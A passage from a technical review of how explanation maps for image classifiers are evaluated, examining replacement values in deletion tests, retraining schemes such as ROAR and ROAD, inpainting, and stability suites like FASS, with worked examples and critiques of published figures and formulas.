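| Blur | Its main colours and rough shape | Missing detail |
| Random noise | Its outline | Grain and hard edges |
| Pieces of other photographs | Its outline | Seams and contradictory objects |
| Generated content | Whatever the generator can infer from the surroundings | Usually little |

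In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared 11 replacement values, including black, mean colours, noise and shuffled pixels, on how much information they removed and how unnatural they made the picture. They measured information removal by how far the network's logits fell as the replacement covered more of the picture. They measured unnaturalness by the distance between the altered picture and the nearest training picture, using the network's internal features instead of raw pixels. The replacements that removed more information also took the picture further from the training data, and none did well on both measures. The replacements were also not neutral, because a ResNet50 still predicted some class with high confidence in most cases when the replacement filled the whole picture.

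What counts as unnatural also depends on the network. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) covered random regions of pictures and recorded the average probability the network assigned to the original class. With mean-colour patches, a standard ResNet50 soon stopped recognising the class, but a ResNet50 trained on heavily altered pictures still recognised it when most of the picture was covered.

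Pieces of other training photographs did worst in this test, probably because the image then contained evidence for two classes. Content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, did best. Blücher and colleagues treat a high probability as a sign of a reliable replacement, but it could also mean that the replacement removed very little, since an untouched picture would score highest. Another of their results eases this concern. A vision transformer can skip image patches, which can't restore anything, and its class probabilities then closely matched those with diffusion content.

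### How the replacement favours some methods

Even for a linear model, the replacement value can decide which explanation method scores best. Let the class score be $S(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$. Turning pixel $i$ black lowers the score by $w_i x_i$, so removing pixels from the largest $w_i x_i$ to the smallest minimizes the deletion area. Picard and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients, RISE, occlusion sensitivity and the gradient multiplied by the image all produce this order. If the test instead adds random noise to a pixel, the average change in the score depends only on $w_i$. They name the plain gradient and SmoothGrad as optimal for that test.

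| Pixel | Value | Weight | Fall in score when black | Fall when noise darkens it by 0.1 on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Second | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The second pixel matters more in the black test and the first matters more in the noise test, although the model and the picture are the same. The noise in the paper's proposition has values between 0 and 1, so it brightens pixels. Brightening a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, so reversing the paper's order gives the smallest deletion area. With darkening noise, as in the table, the proposition holds. With either kind of noise, the best order depends only on the weights.

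Real networks show the same sensitivity. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement value. The insertion ranking barely changed on a ResNet50, although on a linear model insertion is just as sensitive as deletion.

They attribute the difference to where each test collects its score. Insertion starts from a picture made entirely of replacement values, and about 80 per cent of the area under its curve comes from out-of-distribution images. For deletion, 80 per cent of the area comes from steps at which the picture is still mostly familiar. The method that scores best at insertion makes the picture recognisable to the network in the fewest steps, and this task is much the same whether the starting picture is black or grey. A stable insertion ranking is therefore weak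 evidence that the ranking is right. On a vision transformer, the insertion ranking was less stable.

Picard and colleagues propose a replacement made separately for each network, an image in which that network detects nothing. They fix the strength $r$ of every spatial frequency at the dataset's average, so that the image has the statistics of a photograph. They then adjust the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the patterns lie, until the output of the second-to-last layer $f_\ell$ is close to zero:

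$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(re^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns frequencies back into pixels. This image removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data. Part of that success follows from the design, because features of zero are never further from the training data than the smallest training features are from zero. A deletion test also inserts only pieces of the image, and a piece placed beside part of a kingfisher may not be neutral even if the whole image is.

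### Retraining on deleted images

Hooker and colleagues made the damaged pictures familiar to the network instead. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute an explanation map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked 10 per cent of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
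4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
5. Repeat for 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, training five networks each time and averaging their accuracy.

Deleting the pixels that a good map ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly. The experiments covered ImageNet, food photographs and bird photographs, and needed 540 altered datasets. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages noisy maps, did worse than a single map. Only two methods clearly beat the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

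To justify retraining, Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 inputs:

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=(z>0)$$

The label $y$ depends on $z$, and $a$ is zero for the last 12 inputs, so those contain only noise. The worst possible ranking removes these noise inputs first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 noise inputs had been removed.

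The example also shows a weakness of ROAR. All 16 inputs share the noise $\eta$, so a linear model can use the last 12 to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the first four. The original model therefore gives weight to the noise inputs, and a faithful explanation should mark them. Without those inputs, a retrained model can cancel $\eta$ using the four informative inputs alone. ROAR correctly detects that the 12 inputs are dispensable for predicting from this data, but not that the explained model was using them.

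The same thing can happen with photographs. Suppose a network recognises kingfishers only by their heads, although the breast would identify them equally well. A faithful map then marks the head. Once ROAR has removed the head from every picture, the new network learns to use the breast, accuracy hardly falls, and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the last redundant feature is removed, which is one reason they test several levels of removal.

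### The shape of the deleted area

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from where the pixels were deleted. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that has to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so ROAR paints over it. The retrained network can still answer correctly by checking which side is painted over. Its accuracy therefore stays high, and ROAR gives the good map a poor score.

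They describe the leak with mutual information $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another. With $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask of deleted pixels and $x'$ for the altered picture,

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\,|\,M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\,|\,x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third term offsets the second only to the extent that the altered image hides the mask.

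In the left-right example, the two sides are equally common, so the class carries one bit of information. The remaining pixels add nothing to what the mask reveals about the class, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the side completely, so the second term is 1. The painted picture shows exactly where the mask is, so the third term is 0. The altered picture therefore still contains the full bit, so a retrained network can classify every picture correctly.

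Rong and colleagues' test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the mask hard to detect. It replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. In a larger hole, the neighbours may be missing too, so the program solves for all the missing pixels together. With this change, the rankings of explanation methods were much more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first. Results with and without retraining also became so similar that the researchers dropped the retraining, cutting computation by up to 99 per cent. They note that the mask can't be hidden completely, because both the mask and the picture depend on the class.

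ROAD shares a bias with ROAR towards blurrier masks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished explanation maps without using the network or the data. This can't add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR score. On three datasets, blurrier masks tended to score better, and the pattern also appeared with ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps raised their ROAR result on CIFAR-10 to the level of Grad-CAM's. In the same test, removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation didn't reduce accuracy until 70 per cent of them were gone.

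Redundancy between neighbouring pixels probably explains this bias. If a map removes scattered pixels from a kingfisher's wing, the remaining pixels still show the wing, and ROAD's averaging nearly restores the missing ones. A smooth map removes the whole wing, which destroys more information even if the original network relied on only a few of those pixels.

### Negative values in the retraining test

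In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) attribute ROAR's poor results for established methods largely to how it handles the signs of attribution values. ROAR removes pixels from the highest value down, so it removes those with strongly negative values last, and these often lie on the object.

A pixel can get a negative value even if it supports the correct class. Suppose blue plumage adds 1 to the kingfisher logit and 3 to the jay logit. If the logits are 3 for kingfisher and 0 for jay without the plumage, they are 4 and 3 with it, and the kingfisher probability falls from 0.95 to 0.73. A map of the kingfisher probability correctly gives the plumage a negative value. ROAR then leaves the plumage in the picture, where a retrained network can use it to tell kingfishers from most other birds.

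This may also help explain which methods performed best in the original experiments. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad can't produce negative values, so they never leave strongly negative pixels behind. The noise reduction from averaging probably isn't the full explanation, because ordinary SmoothGrad also averages and did badly.

Cai and colleagues suggest two corrections. The first is to rank pixels by absolute value before removing them. The second is to keep the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, so that a good map preserves accuracy. A map then no longer has to mark every useful feature in the data. In the earlier example, a map that marks only the kingfisher's head would now do well, because the head is enough for the new network.

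They also replace full retraining with a short fine-tuning of the explained network's last layer. The hidden layers stay fixed, so the network can't reorganise itself around features it didn't use before. Fine-tuning uses a tenth of the training pictures and a tenth of the usual training rounds, which makes it about 100 times as fast. Their final score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the highest-ranked pixels and one for removing those with the largest absolute values, and a higher score is better.

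| Dataset and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, SwinT (a transformer) | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Under ROAR, all three methods scored below a random ranking on the three small datasets when 90 per cent of pixels were removed, and their order varied between datasets. In the new tests, Integrated Gradients always ranked first on these datasets.

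The evidence for the correction is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, on theoretical grounds, and they counted agreement with that order as a success. The test also replaces deleted pixels with the baseline value that Integrated Gradients starts from. Picard and colleagues' linear model shows that a black replacement favours Integrated Gradients over the other two methods. Repeating the comparison with noise as the replacement would show how much of its lead remains. The SwinT result is more convincing evidence for the test because it contradicted the researchers' expectation.

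### Fine-tuning on random masks

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) lists F-Fidelity among the attempts to cope with out-of-distribution images. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the network on images with randomly masked areas before any explanation map is used. The removal test then runs on the fine-tuned network, deleting no more at once than the network has learned to handle. The same fine-tuned network is used for every explanation method. Because the random masks are unrelated to the class, the network can't learn to infer the class from the shape of a hole.

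Of Blücher and colleagues' two ResNet50s, the one trained on heavily altered pictures had learned to ignore blank patches, which supports the idea of fine-tuning on masked images. But random masks don't look like the masks that explanation maps produce. If a network is fine-tuned on small scattered gaps, the single large hole cut by a Grad-CAM map may itself still cause errors, and those errors would raise Grad-CAM's score. The fine-tuned network may also use different evidence from the original network, which is the one the map explains.

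### Generated content

An inpainting model seems to avoid unnatural pictures by filling a hole with plausible content, but that content can include the evidence the test meant to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, the deletion test removes it, and the inpainting model paints new snow. The class score doesn't fall, so the map fails the test despite being faithful. If the test removes the dog instead, the model adds even more snow.

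LIME normally hides a superpixel by filling it with its mean colour. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, instead used LaMa, a fast inpainting model, and found a similar problem, with LaMa redrawing hidden objects from small parts that the mask had left visible. In one photograph, the mask covered three rose hips but missed some pixels at their edges, and LaMa painted the rose hips back in. Widening the mask by a few pixels covered these remnants. In another example, the class probability stayed high without a margin but dropped sharply with an eight-pixel one.

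They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the network features of two collections of pictures. Lower values mean more similar collections.

| Replacement in LIME | Distance from real photographs | Agreement between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 30.5 | 0.889 |
| DeepFill, an older inpainting model | 56.5 | 0.723 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | 0.852 |

Images filled in by DeepFill were further from real photographs than images filled in with the mean colour, so generated content isn't necessarily more natural. LaMa's low distance isn't enough to show that it works well either, because a model that restored every hidden object perfectly would also score close to 0 and would be useless for removing evidence.

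LaMa also made the explanations slightly less stable than the mean colour did. Lindl and colleagues measured stability by how closely ten runs on the same picture agreed on the ranking of the ten most important superpixels. They suspect that agreement fell because LaMa fills a superpixel differently depending on which other superpixels are missing. Computing a map took about 12 seconds with LaMa, compared with 4 for the mean colour.

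D'Amicantonio and Bondarev used a control that would also suit deletion tests on photographs. They studied networks that flag crimes and accidents in surveillance video, using a diffusion model to regenerate the video's features without certain events. They compared removing the events that lead to an outcome with removing the same number of random elements. Both changes moved the features about equally far, but removing the events changed the scores of all six networks far more. When they trained the generator to make the regenerated versions differ from each other, the scores just tracked how far the features moved. An image test could likewise compare inpainting the kingfisher's head with inpainting a random area that changes the picture by the same amount.

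### Optimising the two areas directly

If insertion and deletion areas define a good explanation, a program can search for the map with the best areas. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce such maps, while the classifier itself stays unchanged. Their method, Ra-NEM, learns from 10,000 photographs:

1. The second network reads the classifier's internal features and proposes a ranking of the pixels.
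2. The program draws a random number $k$ and keeps only the $k$ highest-ranked pixels. It fills the rest with black, blur or noise, chosen at random.
3. Training adjusts the second network so that the classifier's probability for the original class rises.

Sampling random values of $k$ approximates the whole insertion curve without running the classifier once for every pixel. Adding a little random noise to the ranking makes it possible to approximate a gradient, which a hard choice of the top $k$ pixels doesn't have.

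The training goal only rewards keeping the right pixels, so it is an insertion test with three replacement values. The paper treats deletion as the reverse of insertion, but its deletion formula removes the least important pixels first. Ra-NEM still did well when the most important pixels were removed first. On a ResNet50, blacking out 17 per cent of the picture was enough to change the label with Ra-NEM, compared with 24 per cent for RISE and 31 per cent for Integrated Gradients.

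Averaged over four classifiers, insertion area minus deletion area was 0.494 for Ra-NEM and 0.422 for RISE, though RISE scored higher on VGG16. Ra-NEM was also the least sensitive to small noise. It passed the randomisation check, but that was almost inevitable because its second network was trained on the features of the trained classifier. Randomising the classifier makes its features meaningless to the second network, so the map has to change.

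A single ranking of regions can't always be best at every size. Suppose region A alone gives a class probability of 0.3, while B and C give nothing separately but 0.9 together. A ranking must put A first to pick the best single region, but then its top two can't be B and C, the best pair. Zhang and McMillan's results suggest a more serious risk, because their optimised masks raised insertion scores by making the network use a different internal pathway. Ra-NEM uses three replacement values, which makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one of them, but only checking the pathway would show whether its maps rely on the original features.

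### Whether rankings survive a new replacement value

Rankings often change with the replacement value, especially between methods with similar scores. Blücher and colleagues tested this with 40 set-ups. They combined five replacements (mean colour, a colour from the picture, pieces of training photographs, simple inpainting and diffusion) with four region sizes and two networks. Each set-up ranked five explanation methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. For three of the methods, two replacements and two removal orders were enough to reverse the result:

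| Replacement | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of training photographs | Most important | Integrated Gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Plain gradient |
| Pieces of training photographs | Least important | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion | Most important | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
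| Diffusion | Least important | Integrated Gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Plain gradient |

Much of the disagreement arises because the tests differ in how far a good map can move the score from its random-order value. Let $R$ be the average class probability when regions are removed in random order. If the replacement is very disruptive, $R$ might be 0.2. A perfect map can then lower the most-important-first area by at most 0.2, but it can raise the least-important-first area by up to 0.8. With a gentle replacement and an $R$ of 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. When the limit is small, the methods' scores are close together, so small chance differences determine their ranking.

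Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two gains:

$$\mathrm{SRG}=(R-A_{\text{most}})+(A_{\text{least}}-R)=A_{\text{least}}-A_{\text{most}}$$

Here $A_{\text{most}}$ and $A_{\text{least}}$ are the areas for the two removal orders. $R$ cancels out, which leaves the area between the two curves, a measure Samek and colleagues had used. This score is called the symmetric relevance gain. With it, the 40 set-ups produced only seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of layer-wise relevance propagation's score across the set-ups fell to 0.0005, from at least 0.011 with either removal order alone.

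Using the same replacement in the explanation and the test still gave a small advantage. In a test with simple inpainting, Shapley values computed with the same inpainting scored 0.47, and those computed with the mean colour scored 0.40. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35, so Shapley values did better even when the replacements didn't match.

Picard and colleagues repeated the combined test with 12 explanation methods and 10 replacement values, and found its ranking as unstable as the others. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues used too few replacements that remove a lot of information. The number of methods probably matters too, because 12 methods have many more close pairs that can swap places than six do. Cancelling $R$ also doesn't make the pictures more natural. If a network reacts oddly to black patches with a certain shape, that reaction affects both curves.

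Møller and colleagues found a more stable order for three methods on ConvNeXt. The scores are insertion area minus deletion area, so higher is better:

| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Black | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM trained with all three replacements, so its lead is unsurprising. RISE and Integrated Gradients did not, and their order also stayed the same, but the gap between them shrank from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur.

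## Separating the explanation method from the accuracy of the model

Changing only the value that replaces deleted pixels can change which explanation method scores best on a deletion test. Changing the network can do the same, and this is harder to avoid because every explanation map is computed for a particular network.

### How the network enters the score

The effect is easiest to see in localisation tests. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise diseases on chest X-rays, then fine-tuned one version to keep its Grad-CAM maps inside the outlines that radiologists had drawn and another to keep them outside. The hit rate is the share of X-rays on which the map's strongest point lies inside the outline.

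| Network | Collapsed lung tissue: AUC | Hit rate | Widened central chest: AUC | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Trained to mark inside | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained to mark outside | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Grad-CAM was the explanation method for every network, and the networks detected collapsed lung tissue about equally well. Anyone who tested Grad-CAM on only the third network would have concluded that the method can't find disease.

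The experiment doesn't prove that the fine-tuned networks diagnose from different parts of the X-ray, because their training acted directly on the Grad-CAM maps. A network could have learned to produce a different map while using much the same evidence. Whether or not the evidence changed, the maps differ because of the networks' weights, not the Grad-CAM procedure.

The effect of training on the map also depends on the explanation method. The share of the map's importance inside the outline differed between the two kinds of training by 0.174 with SmoothGrad on a Swin transformer, but by only 0.002 with layer-wise relevance propagation on a DenseNet-201. Baniecki and colleagues therefore treat localisation as a property of the network and the method together.

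A stability score depends on the network as well as the explanation method, because a map explains a particular prediction and should usually change when the prediction does. Suppose a method's maps have an average similarity of 0.8 when the label survives a change to the picture and 0.3 when it doesn't. The overall average is 0.75 for a network that keeps its label on 90 per cent of the altered pictures, but 0.50 for one that keeps it on 40 per cent, although the method behaves identically in both cases. Deletion scores also depend on the network, since halving its logits changed them.

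In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell looked for a direct link between accuracy and stability on 25 tabular datasets. They lowered accuracy by giving the models less training data, refitted each model on 200 random samples, and compared the resulting feature rankings. More accurate models had more consistent rankings. But models fitted to less data also differ more from one another, which could explain the result even if accuracy itself has no effect.

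### Robust networks and smoother gradients

Even when the label stays the same, a robust network may have more stable maps. Gradient maps change less where the class score has little curvature, and adversarial training penalises curvature. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) states that robust networks generally do better on sensitivity tests. Consistent with this, Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the similarity of gradient maps under noise on all three of their datasets.

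Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, argue that the two kinds of robustness need not go together. They perturbed each image to make its explanation map resemble another image's map, then measured the remaining distance between the two maps. A larger distance counts as a more robust explanation. They then added a term to adversarial training that either penalised or rewarded changes in the map under random noise. The table shows the results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with distances in units of $10^{-7}$. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

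| Training | Accuracy under attack, % | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share of distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| Adversarial | 35.1 | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59% |
| Adversarial, map changes penalised | 35.3 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% |
| Adversarial, map changes rewarded | 34.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60% |

The three adversarially trained networks are almost equally accurate under attack, but the remaining distance varies sixfold between them. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust classification doesn't imply robust explanations.

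Most of that sixfold difference existed before the attack, which reduced the distance by about 60 per cent in all three cases. The starting distance depends on how widely the maps spread importance. Suppose two maps have no pixels in common and each divides a total importance of 1 equally among $k$ pixels. The squared distance between them is $2/k$, or 0.2 for 10 pixels and 0.02 for 100. Chen and colleagues observed that their penalty spread importance over more pixels and their reward concentrated it on fewer, so the measure may partly reflect sparsity.

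The ResNet18 results are better evidence. The attack closed 56 per cent of the distance with ordinary training and 32 per cent with adversarial training, which supports the usual view. When training rewarded map changes, the attack closed 48 per cent, although accuracy under attack stayed at 29 per cent. Map stability and accuracy under attack can therefore vary separately to some extent, but this network's accuracy on untouched pictures had also fallen from 67 to 39 per cent.

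Chen and colleagues also added random noise and found that the distance to the target map did not change less in more robust networks. This doesn't contradict Bhusal and colleagues, because a map can change a lot while staying the same distance from an unrelated map.

Nielsen and colleagues asked instead whether robust networks have more faithful maps. They compared an ordinary ResNet18, a ResNet18 trained on noisy pictures, and a Bayesian network, which uses probability distributions as weights. Their test repeatedly adds a tenth of the explanation map $a$ to the picture:

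$$x_{s+1}=x_s+0.1\,a$$

A fast fall in accuracy counts as evidence that an explanation is faithful. No network was consistently best across one set of everyday photographs and three sets of medical images, although the Bayesian network did best with plain gradients.

This result provides little information about stability. The test result also depends on the network, because a network that is robust to small changes may lose little accuracy no matter how faithful the map is. Nielsen and colleagues divide by the accuracy under random noise, which corrects for robustness to noise but not for robustness to changes in the direction of the gradient.

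The smoother-gradient effect is therefore plausible and has some direct support, but a network's accuracy under attack is a poor substitute for measuring how much its explanation maps change.

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar built the Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS) to remove the effect of changed predictions. It works as follows:

1. Alter the picture in one of five ways.
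2. Discard the pair if the network's top class changes, and report the retention rate.
3. Compute both maps and compare them by SSIM, Spearman correlation and the overlap of the 100 highest values.
4. Average the three results:

$$\mathrm{FASS}=\frac13\left(\mathrm{SSIM}+\frac{\rho_s+1}{2}+J_{100}\right)$$

The experiments covered about 70,000 pictures and 6.4 million maps, using four explanation methods, three datasets and four networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the retention rates, in per cent, from Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's supplement, averaged over the four networks.

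| Change to the picture | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 34.9 | 55.3 | 57.8 |
| Shift by 20 pixels | 0.2 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Brightness multiplied by 1.5 | 2.3 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.15 | 20.0 | 71.2 | 76.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 40 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | 3.0 |

COCO contains everyday scenes with several objects in each. Grad-CAM had the highest combined score for every network and dataset. The main table gives these averages for ImageNet, and the column with the actual correlation shows its value before the formula rescales it.

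| Method | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled | Actual correlation | Top-100 overlap | FASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The paper doesn't label the Spearman column as rescaled, but the combined scores add up only if it is. The 0.603 for Integrated Gradients therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, so the change to the picture scrambled most of the pixel ranking. The rescaling also undermines Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's claim that LIME's maps are spatially unstable but comparatively stable in their ranking. They base this on 0.582 being well above 0.342, but 0.582 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16, which is a weak basis for calling the ranking stable.

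### Problems with the retention rates

The main paper reports an average retention of 63.3 per cent on ImageNet, which its other figures rule out. The highest rates it lists for the five changes, on any network and dataset, are 88.1, 0.6, 9.0, 94.4 and 11.7 per cent. These average 41 per cent, so no dataset's average can be higher.

A possible explanation is in the supplement, where rotation and noise alone average 63.3 per cent on ImageNet, while all five changes average about 25 per cent. The 11.5 per cent reported for CIFAR-10 does cover all five. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that ImageNet has the best retention because the networks were trained on it, but averaged over all five changes, COCO is slightly higher, at about 27 per cent.

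Some of the low rates are also hard to believe. On ImageNet, three of the five changes had a retention rate below 0.1 per cent, the rate expected from a network that picked one of the 1,000 classes at random for each altered picture. The paper suggests that the black strip left by a shift makes the picture unfamiliar. But a 15-degree rotation blackens about 10 per cent of the frame, compared with about 9 per cent for a 20-pixel shift, and more than half of the rotated pictures kept their label. A processing error affecting only some of the changes seems more likely.

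The main paper adds that the smallest of its 240 conditions had 553 retained pairs. That can't be right if retention was below 0.1 per cent, because the ImageNet set had 40,000 pictures and fewer than 40 pairs would remain.

The COCO results have a different problem, which is that the networks weren't trained on COCO. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar only replaced each network's final layer with a new one for COCO's 80 kinds of object. The new layer's weights were presumably random, so its classes don't correspond to those objects. If such a layer gives most pictures the same class, retention is high for that reason alone. ResNet-50's predicted class stayed the same for 88.1 per cent of rotated COCO pictures, compared with 58.8 per cent on ImageNet. Grad-CAM's combined score was 0.671 on COCO, not far below its 0.722 on ImageNet, so a high score evidently doesn't require a network that can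 classify the objects correctly.

### What remains of the FASS results

The paper reports that rotation and shifts disturb maps more than colour changes or noise. Since almost no shifted pictures passed the filter, this result mostly compares rotation with noise. The paper acknowledges that the maps no longer line up after a rotation, but it describes no step for turning them back. A 15-degree turn moves a point 80 pixels from the centre by 21 pixels. That is less than the width of one Grad-CAM cell but enough to misalign the fine detail of a gradient map, so a method whose maps turn exactly with the image could still score badly.

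Nor was rotation always worse. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP both averaged 0.44 under rotation and 0.42 under noise.

LIME's scores need particular caution. The main text marks its CIFAR-10 and COCO components as estimates. It gives LIME a combined COCO score of 0.320, but the supplement's figures average 0.47, which would put LIME above GradientSHAP. Grad-CAM's ImageNet scores conflict similarly. The main table gives 0.722, but the averages for the four networks range from 0.790 to 0.829.

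Noise on ImageNet is the most informative condition because the maps need no alignment, the final layer was trained, and about 70 per cent of pairs passed the filter on every network.

| | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, % | 70.1 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 73.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.822 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.613 | 0.768 |
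| GradientSHAP | 0.572 | 0.572 | 0.568 | 0.626 |
| LIME | 0.470 | 0.490 | 0.470 | 0.570 |

The methods rank in the same order on all four networks, although the chance level probably differs between coarse and fine maps. The evidence is weaker for the paper's other main conclusion, that the choice of method matters more than the choice of network. Switching from Integrated Gradients to Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 gains 0.05, while keeping Integrated Gradients and switching from ConvNeXt-Tiny to ViT-B/16 gains 0.16.

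### Matching the class logit

A filter that checks only the label keeps pairs in which the network's confidence has collapsed, as long as the top class is unchanged. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention limiting the change in confidence as a possible extension. Kiourti and colleagues had already limited the change in the class logit of their generated neighbours to $\delta$. Their score, output-similarity robustness, is the average distance between the maps, so lower values are better.

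The neighbours come from a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns 100 random numbers into a picture. The discriminator is trained to distinguish that picture from about 1,500 identical copies of the original, which pushes the generator to produce pictures close to the original. Two more terms in the generator's training are meant to control the logit and preserve the class. Training takes about 46 seconds for each CIFAR-10 picture and three minutes for each chest X-ray.

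Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a bad classifier for each dataset to see whether the score depends on the classifier's accuracy. They stopped training the bad ones after one or two passes through the training data.

| Dataset | Well trained, accuracy | Badly trained, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

Ordinary sensitivity ranked the explanation methods differently on the two classifiers. On the X-rays, for example, guided backpropagation ranked third for the good classifier and last for the bad one. Kiourti and colleagues report that their own score gave the same order for both classifiers on every dataset. They show this only in bar charts, without the numerical scores readers would need to see how close the methods were.

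Ranking the methods in the same order on both classifiers doesn't prove that the score measures the explanation method alone. The formula doesn't rescale the maps, so a method with small values gets a small distance. If gradient maps have smaller values than another method's maps on both classifiers, the gradient will probably rank as more robust on both for that reason alone. A map that never changes would also rank first every time. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, which Kiourti and colleagues see as a possible trade-off.

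The generator's training formula also doesn't enforce the limit it is supposed to enforce. As printed, the term for the logit is

$$\mathcal L_y=\begin{cases}|S_c(x)-S_c(\tilde x)-\delta| & \text{if } S_c(x)-S_c(\tilde x)<\delta\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the original picture $x$ has a class logit of 12 and $\delta$ is 5, the value in the paper's examples.

| Logit of the generated picture | Change | Penalty | Within the limit? |
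|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | No |

The picture with a perfectly matched logit gets a penalty of 5, and the one far outside the limit gets none. The formula therefore pushes the logit down by at least $\delta$ instead of at most $\delta$. A penalty that matched the definition would be

$$\max\big(0,\;|S_c(x)-S_c(\tilde x)|-\delta\big)$$

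The class term has a similar fault. It measures how uncertain the network's prediction is for the generated image, so it rewards confidence in any class, including the wrong one.

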